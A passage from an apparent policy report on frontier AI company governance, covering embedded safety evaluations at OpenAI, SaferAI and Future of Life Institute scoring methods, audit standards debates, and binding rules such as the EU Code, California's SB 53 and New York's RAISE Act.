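Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce says it does not have "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the assessment staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation,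 which also hears disputes, so managers can't keep bad news from those directors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying training, testing and internal use, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. That right already mattered by early December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

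Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An ordinary employee would normally see many of these messages, which might show whether staff privately doubted a test result. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says evaluators will get source code, training data and other resources its own researchers use.

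Staff may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees don't know what they may say.

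Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. That seems right, because although OpenAI has begun real work with capable outsiders, their access falls well short of an employee's. Apollo's four-month investigation is within the time range for an AAL-2 audit, but it covers only one danger, and no one has announced an AAL-2 audit of either company as a whole.

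### Whether audits need a standards board first

A weak audit could be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise be careful. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing audit standards without a permanent board to maintain them is "actively harmful". The standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date, and a company can use a passing result to look safer than it is.

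Their main reason is that the technology changes quickly. Within about a year of its launch, ChatGPT had a new underlying model, could handle images and let customers adapt it to their own uses. A standard designed for the original product would have missed most of these changes. Other people's inventions can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. No earlier internal audit had tested for that.

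After the investigation into the Hugging Face incident, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. An auditor using a checklist written for single chatbots could have passed OpenAI's systems without examining the danger that caused the incident.

Manheim and colleagues want a board that keeps revising the standards and the methods, as similar bodies do in accounting and nuclear power. It would have auditors examine the finished product, how a company develops its models, and whether staff take safety seriously. It would also consult people whom AI might harm.

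Brundage and colleagues' proposal implies a reply to that paper. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But they would begin audits before it exists. Reports that state their assurance level and expire when conditions change are less likely to mislead, and auditors need practice before anyone can write good rules for them.

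The two sides mostly disagree about whether audits should start before there is a board to oversee auditors. Starting audits now seems better, because the reviews at OpenAI found weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But the safeguards in the reply depend on auditors labelling their own work honestly, and no one can yet punish an auditor who calls three weeks of interviews an AAL-2 audit. A board might not solve this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest in financial audit survived the reforms after Enron, and Manheim and colleagues warn that an industry can capture the body that sets its standards.

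Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the audits themselves. A second team could repeat part of one audit in ten, chosen at random after the first team has finished. Auditors would then know in advance that they had some chance of being caught if they missed a problem, such as a large customer's exemption from a safety filter.

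## Scoring a company against a standard

Most outsiders who need to judge a frontier developer, such as water companies, insurers, journalists and job applicants, have to rely mostly on what it publishes. Several groups read those documents and use them to score developers, as Guidelight did for the control of AI systems. For corporate governance, the most useful scores come from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

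### How SaferAI scored twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul summit promise to publish a frontier safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers turned the recommendations in SaferAI's own framework, by Campos and colleagues, into 65 criteria that a reader could look for in a written document. The criteria fall into the framework's four parts, from risk identification to risk governance, and each part counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each part, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each practice was.

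They scored every criterion on the same scale:

| Score | What the company's framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Signs of a plan, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

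The wording of a promise affects its score. "We may consider" earns less than "we will", because a framework is supposed to commit the company before it is under pressure. On a few criteria, a company can earn full marks in more than one way. If its own tests are weak, for example, it can bring in outsiders to run rigorous ones.

One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and published a reason for each score, along with quotations and suggestions for improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks the researchers misread.

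The scores were based only on the companies' frameworks. SaferAI's 2024 ratings had also included research papers and reports on individual models, but these may describe something a company did only once, and counting them favours companies that publish a lot. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but scored 0% for the practice because its framework didn't promise to continue it.

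Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a benchmark from older industries that they didn't expect AI companies to meet yet, so the scores look worse than they are. A more realistic benchmark is the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would get 51%, almost three times the median.

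### What the study found about governance

Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Most of the companies had rules for deciding whether to release a model, but few had described anyone independent who could challenge or check the decision:

| Practice | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for release decisions | 75% (six companies) | Nine of the twelve scored 50% or more |
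| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Nine scored 0%, so the median was 0% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 90% (G42) | Meta scored 25% and the other ten 0% |
| Central risk team | 50% (NVIDIA) | Nine scored 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Anthropic scored 25% and the other nine 10% or less |

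The seven companies with 0% for internal audit were Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Several of these are large listed companies that almost certainly employ internal auditors. The score means that their safety frameworks give internal auditors no role in managing AI risk. The auditors might check the company's accounts but never review tests of an AI model's hacking ability.

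Even the better scores can rest on limited commitments. Microsoft got its 50% for stating that its framework falls under the company's usual governance procedures, including independent internal audit. That leaves open whether the auditors assess the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That review could confirm that someone had written a report on a filter, but not that the filter worked.

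Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice. A company that copied the best governance provisions would score 75%, against a median of 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, it would score 28%, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and airlines but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This should encourage boards, because a company can appoint a risk officer before those methods are developed.

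G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came second for governance and third overall. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. G42 may have scored well simply because it took good advice, but a reader should check its high marks against the framework's text before treating it as a model.

The study is also dated, because it scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so they are a better starting point for judging a company today, though a rating may cover an older version of the company's framework.

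### How one score adds up

The Future of Life Institute used nearly the same governance criteria in a table it published with the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The table gives Anthropic 35% for "advisory and challenge", the part that covers risk officers and the people around them. The score is the average of six items with equal weights:

| Item | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|
| Executive risk officer with enough resources | 75% |
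| Committee that advises managers on risk | 10% |
| System for tracking risks | 50% |
| People who can challenge managers' decisions | 25% |
| System for reporting risk to senior managers and the board | 50% |
| Central risk team | 0% |
| Average | 210 ÷ 6 = 35% |

"Advisory and challenge" counts for 20% of the governance score, and governance counts for a quarter of the overall score. Anthropic scored 35% on advisory and challenge, which contributed 7 points to its governance score of 48%. If it had set up a central risk team good enough to score 75% on that item, its advisory and challenge score would have risen to 47.5%. That would have added 2.5 points to its governance score but only about 0.6 to its overall score. Adding a whole department can barely change the overall score, so a reader interested in one arrangement will learn more from the score for that item.

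A score also depends heavily on how strict the scorers are. If they had placed each of Anthropic's six items one step lower on the scale, except the one already at zero, the average would have been 18% instead of 35%. If they had placed every item one step higher, it would have been 54%. Scorers have to judge whether a paragraph has "important gaps" or "minor gaps", and reasonable people could differ by a step. Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the percentages, as long as the same people scored every company equally strictly.

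Stelling and colleagues later gave Anthropic 75% instead of 50% for reporting to senior managers and the board. That one-step difference raises the average from 35% to 39%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses a panel of experts instead of fixed weights to score companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies.

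Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall |
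|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The column headings are easy to misread. "Governance and accountability" covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Risk ownership, independent oversight and audits come under the middle column, "Safety frameworks", which also covers tests and safeguards. That column is therefore the better starting point for a board member comparing risk officers and auditors. For it, the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own panel assigns the grades.

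In that column, the panel's complaints were mostly about who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker on severe risks and no audit of its framework. The institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. Reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so nothing connected its risk thresholds to its decisions.

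Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy was reasonable as written, but the panel marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company.

The July 2025 edition of the index covered seven companies (Hardin, 2025). In its governance table, Anthropic scored 48%, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. The December 2025 edition gave eight companies overall grades. By July 2026, Meta had risen from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek had fallen from D to F.

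OpenAI's apparent drop from C+ to C may only be a difference in labelling. Its score of 2.28 is much closer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0), and the text of the 2026 report gives its grade as C+. The institute also added one panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a small change in an overall grade doesn't necessarily mean that the company behaved differently.

A few indicators measure a company's relations with the institute, or its politics, more than its safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A well-run company could reasonably decline to sign. Both indicators are in the "Information sharing" domain, so they don't affect the two governance columns.

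### Why the two methods disagree

SaferAI's study and the index overlap, but they measure different things:

| | SaferAI's study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Twelve that had published a framework | Nine, chosen mainly for their capable models |
| Evidence | The frameworks only | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey |
| Weights | Fixed and published | Left to each expert |
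| Scorers | SaferAI's researchers | Seven outside experts |
| What readers can check | The reason for each score | The evidence, but not each expert's grades |

Google DeepMind and Meta rank differently under different standards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, a website that also scores developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer promises, especially on working out how a harm could happen, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index and AI Lab Watch also give credit for safety research and for reports on individual models.

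A one-point lead means very little, since the study's own figures vary by more than that. G42's governance score is 38% in the main table but 42% in the discussion.

The two methods also give very different impressions of the same company. Anthropic got 49% for governance from SaferAI and a B- from the panel for a domain that includes governance. The scores are hard to compare because nobody has matched the two scales and the panel was looking at a later version of Anthropic's policy, but a reader used to school marks might take the 49% as a failure and the B- as a decent pass. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had weakened safety frameworks across the industry, yet the company still came first in that domain.

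Fixed criteria are better for a company that wants to know what to change, because it can see where it lost marks. A panel is better at noticing problems the criteria don't cover, such as a company ignoring its own good policy. But the panel's averages can hide disagreement. Three Cs give the same average as a B, a C and a D, and outsiders can't tell which happened because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

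### Documents and conduct

A fair objection is that these scores measure what companies write more than what they do. The hypothetical developer could publish a page on its chief risk officer's duties, show the officer the test results only on the evening before a release, and still score 75%. A competitor whose officer regularly stops releases would score 0% if its framework never mentioned the post.

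Google DeepMind's case shows how much a score can depend on wording. In the July 2025 table, the company got 90% for having a committee that advises managers on risk. Its framework at the time named three internal councils. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the score, although the councils may have kept meeting as before.

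The SaferAI researchers accept that they could underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that publishes a lot, and that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They argue that they chose practices a company ought to describe in public, and that a low score is a fair warning that outsiders can't hold the company to practices it won't describe.

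This is a good defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but a much weaker defence of it as a measure of how likely a company is to cause a disaster. The researchers mostly keep to the narrower claim, but a headline that ranks companies by "safety" may imply the broader one.

The index comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do, because the panel also sees incidents, court cases and investigative reporting. But the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

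The survey fills some gaps, but only for companies that reply. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) welcomed five companies' replies to the December 2025 survey as a win for transparency. Five companies also replied in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four that didn't as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. All four got a D- or an F overall, but so did Z.ai, which replied.

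### Whether the weights decide the ranking

A second objection is that the weights are a matter of judgement. Nobody has shown that a board committee reduces risk four times as much as openness about risk, yet the July 2025 table gives board oversight 20% of the governance score and transparency 5%. Because the weights are public, anyone can change them and see what happens. The last two columns below do this with the scores in that table:

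| Company | Published weights | All six parts equal | Only challenge, audit and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 52% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| xAI | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | 9% |

Weighting the parts equally doesn't change the order. But someone who cares only about independent checks on managers might count just the three parts in the last column, which would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and put Google DeepMind ahead of xAI. Anthropic was ahead because of its decision-making rules, culture and transparency, which are worth having but don't stop a determined chief executive.

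Stelling and colleagues published their criteria, weights and reasons so that readers could reach different conclusions, and they don't claim that their weights are objectively correct. The Future of Life Institute instead lets each expert emphasise what seems most important. It acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent between experts. Readers also can't rerun the calculation, because they don't know what weights each expert used.

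A reader making a particular decision should choose the weights before looking at the scores. A pension fund worried about a reckless chief executive might count only board powers and audits. If its ranking changes completely under another sensible set of weights, the ranking isn't a good reason to prefer one company over another.

### Writing to the rubric

Companies can also raise their scores by learning what the scorers look for. A company could copy the best passage on each criterion from its rivals and publish a framework that would score about 51%, well above any of theirs, without hiring any risk officers.

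The SaferAI researchers recognise that public scores may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. They found that companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may have better practices that the leaders could learn from. They may also find it easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models because they don't expect to build any soon.

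A written promise gives outsiders something to check. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a report on the model and its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Without that commitment, the omission would not have been a breach. The researchers also argue that a detailed framework is partly meant to expose a company to legal consequences, and they mention California's fines for companies that violate their own frameworks.

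A company can respond to that exposure by making its promises vaguer. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. xAI's score for external audit was 50% in the July 2025 table and 10% in SaferAI's study. The lower score at least made the weaker commitment visible, and scorers can discourage such changes by keeping old versions and publishing every change in wording next to the change in score.

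Reserving the top marks for evidence that a practice is in use would also help. A good description of an audit function might then earn at most 50%, and the company could earn the rest by showing that the auditors had finished an audit and that managers had acted on it. This would make copied text much less valuable, but scorers would need to see more than public documents.

### What to ask for beyond the public documents

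An investor, insurer or large customer can often get more than a public scorer can, because the developer wants something from it. A careful assessor should ask for records that staff produced while doing the work, since these are harder to write for the occasion than a policy:

| What the company publishes | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| A risk officer reviews each release | The time the officer received the test results for the last three releases, and any written objections |
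| A board committee oversees severe risks | The papers and minutes from its last two meetings about a release |
| Internal audit covers AI risk | The current audit plan and the list of overdue findings |
| Outsiders test the models | The contract, the full report and any requests for access that the company refused |
| Staff can raise concerns safely | The number of reports last year, what happened to them, and the standard leaving agreement |
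| The company will pause if safeguards fail | Records of a release that it delayed or changed, and who made the decision |

The assessor should choose which releases to examine, because a developer will pick the one with the best paperwork. It also helps to include a release that went badly, since any developer can look well organised when its tests find no problems.

An assessor can learn a lot from dates, which a company can disclose without exposing secrets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. An assessor should therefore ask when internal use began as well as when the model went on sale.

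The assessor should also ask how independent the outside evaluators are. In its 2026 survey, the institute asks companies about their financial and governance ties with each evaluator, and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. The assessor can put the same questions to the evaluators and compare the answers. Talking to former employees can also help, but the assessor should first find out whether they have agreed not to criticise the company, since that may limit what they can say.

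The developer may refuse some requests, perhaps because the records contain dangerous details or information about other customers. It can then offer a redacted copy or let the assessor read the original on its premises. If it refuses even that, the assessor should report the score as a range, because recording a zero would treat an unknown as a known failure. Suppose the assessor can judge four of six equally weighted items, and they average 60%. The company's score then lies between 40% and 73%, depending on the other two. The developer can narrow the range by showing its records, and a customer that needs at least 50% can decline to sign until it does.

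## How voluntary standards become binding

A customer can refuse to sign with a developer that scores badly, but it can't make the developer appoint a risk officer. Governments can, and so to some extent can industry associations. Suppose a standard recommends that a chief risk officer review every release. The recommendation could gain force in several ways:

- A legislature writes it into law. Illinois has done this with outside audits.
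- A regulator accepts it as evidence that a company meets a broader legal duty, as in the European Union.
- A law makes each company publish its own rules and penalises it for breaking them. California works this way.
- Companies join an association that can fine or expel members, as American stockbrokers do.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The Act doesn't specify who inside the company should do this, but a code of practice does. Independent experts drafted the code over nine months for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025.

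The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can follow the Code or show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

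Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter deals with governance. It divides responsibility into four parts and suggests who should hold each:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee for risk or audit, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
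| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is the three lines model with the board above it. A company that follows the whole table is presumed to have met this part of the Code, but it can divide the work differently if that suits its structure. Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single director.

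Commitment 8 also requires the board and senior managers to ensure that people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This partly fills the gap that Campos and colleagues left over the risk officer's budget. The commitment covers culture too, and signs of a healthy one include staff being able to challenge decisions without retaliation from the company.

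The rest of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to write a framework that the regulator can check. The framework must describe how the developer has allocated these responsibilities, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next tier of danger. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and record how and why it changes the framework in any later version.

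CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice and would improve safety if enough developers adopted it. Most large Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta declined. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and without the Code it has to persuade the Commission that its own arrangements are good enough.

A signatory can meet Commitment 8 and still accept a lot of risk, because it chooses its own criteria for what is acceptable. It needs an outside auditor only "as appropriate", which a reluctant company could read narrowly. Much therefore depends on how hard the Commission's AI Office presses for explanations. The experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit expanded to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier AI development.

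### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including "internal governance practices", the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models used only inside the company.

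The law requires the developer to describe how it approaches each subject, but does not specify what a good approach would be. A developer could write in its framework that a committee of managers meets when necessary, since the list does not require a risk officer or a board committee. Similarly, a developer has to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This gives documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 a limited role in the law, but a company could explain that it had considered a standard and adopted only a small part of it.

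A company is bound by its framework once it publishes it, though. In the earlier audit example, 16 of a developer's 412 releases broke its rule on approvals. If the rule existed only in an internal policy, this was a problem for the board. If it was in the published framework, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, or up to $16 million if a court counted each release separately. A four-day delay would cost the same, at the earlier figure of $4 million a day. Such a fine might stop carelessness, but it would hardly deter a company that expected to earn $15 billion by beating a rival to market.

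The developer can also change the promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public could therefore learn of a weaker limit a month after it took effect. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and commits the company to publish no later than the day of the change.

SB 53 is stronger on disclosure. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Outsiders otherwise hear little about this period of internal use. A developer can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

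Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is one of the few parts of the law that directly addresses what a board hears. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, and once they make an initial case, the developer has to disprove it. Nobody else can sue under the law, so a water company harmed because a developer ignored its own framework would need another legal ground.

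Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. That describes the text fairly, but legislators chose to require disclosure partly because nobody had agreed on the right governance arrangements, and a law that mandated the wrong ones would be hard to change.

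### New York, Illinois and the laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows it. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, unless someone is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

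Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the clause.

| Rule | Main governance duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | The Commission can enforce the underlying Act from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish internal governance practices and follow them | From January 2026 |
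| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

The Illinois duty is the easiest for outsiders to check, because an audit either took place or didn't. Its benefit is less certain, because a company can pass an audit by following its own framework even if that framework is weak. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues also show that audits can vary widely in how much assurance they provide. A developer with customers across the country would probably commission one audit for the whole company, so the Illinois rule could affect users in other states.

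Mandatory audits create demand for auditors, including bad ones. Two California measures of 2026 concern auditors. One of them, AB 1405, began as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, with a way for the public to report misconduct. An auditor who presented three weeks of interviews as a deep investigation could lose their registration, though registering wouldn't make an auditor competent.

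An early version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified companies some protection from lawsuits over injuries or damage. That protection would make certification very valuable commercially without making it compulsory. The danger is that certifiers competing for developers' fees have a reason to set low standards, and victims would then find it harder to win compensation from companies that had met them.

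### How OpenAI matches its practice to the rules

A developer that sells in Europe and the United States has to satisfy several of these rules at once. METR showed that one document can cover much of what they require with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. The draft follows the EU Code first and adds what SB 53 requires. It has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, the three parts of the Code's Commitment 8.

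OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU Code. It is a separate document that arranges the relevant parts of the older *Preparedness Framework* for regulators. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for decisions about severe risks and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The law seems to have changed at least the set of risks that OpenAI covers. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. A year later, it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a published document that regulators can hold it to. That framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and these are the same four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess.

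On governance, it is less clear how well OpenAI's arrangements fit. Commitment 8 can be set against what the company has made public:

| Part of Commitment 8 | Closest arrangement at OpenAI | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Many of the Foundation's directors have also sat on the commercial board |
| Ownership | The chief executive, who makes the final decision on releases | The legal framework assigns responsibility to two companies, not to named people |
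| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group and the Head of Preparedness | Safety teams report to an executive who is also responsible for research |
| Assurance | Outside evaluators on particular subjects | The *Preparedness Framework* gave internal auditors no role when SaferAI scored it |

None of this proves a breach, because the Code lets companies allocate the work in other ways, and OpenAI may have shown the AI Office documents that it hasn't published. But the Code's suggested arrangement rules out the combination in the third row.

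Separate legal and working documents can conflict. If the legal document says that OpenAI will do something and the working document lets managers skip it, staff will probably follow the working document, which they use every day. To check for this, an assessor should pick one duty, such as reporting an incident, and ask the people who would carry it out which document they work from. Combining the documents would avoid the conflict, but lawyers might then insist on vaguer wording throughout, since any sentence could become the basis for a fine.

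### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies have also made joint promises that no regulator enforces. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies are to police themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so it includes much of what is in the independent standards.

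The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its promises, such as having an outside auditor, are still concrete enough for journalists and investors to check. The accord might also gain some legal force unintentionally. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have met the accord when it had no auditor could therefore violate SB 53, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

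The Dumfries House Principles are much less precise. King Charles III brought AI executives together at a Scottish country house in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then led confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to stay in control.

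Under one of the principles on governance, developers and the organisations that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Others are that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care must remain real human decisions, and that limits on biological weapons and self-replicating AI need international agreement.

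An outsider couldn't score a company against these sentences. For example, a developer could call almost any division of blame proportionate. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports the foundation's view that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". It also quotes Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who says that putting the principles into practice would take clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, testing, monitoring and the means to intervene. The documents from SaferAI and others start from roughly these requirements.

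The companies' commitment is also unclear. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the principles and sent people to the launch. According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), none had formally signed, and the principles include no duty to report on progress. Other coverage of the launch describes the companies' support without mentioning signatures.

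The principles could still matter if governments build on them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the leaders of the G20 group of large economies to ratify an agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Companies that have publicly endorsed shared responsibility for harm would find it harder to oppose a treaty containing the same principle, but a short statement of values leaves them plenty of room to argue over the details.

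### Appia's specifications

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into specifications that an outside assessor can check. The Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects, hosts Appia.

Suppose a standard says a developer should have "effective oversight" of its models. One assessor might accept an organisation chart, while another might want two years of board minutes. A specification could list the records both must see. The developer could then show the same evidence to several customers or governments instead of answering a slightly different questionnaire for each.

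This would make audits cheaper and easier to compare. But standard-setters may be tempted to specify whatever is easiest to count, such as how often a committee met rather than whether it understood the test results.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

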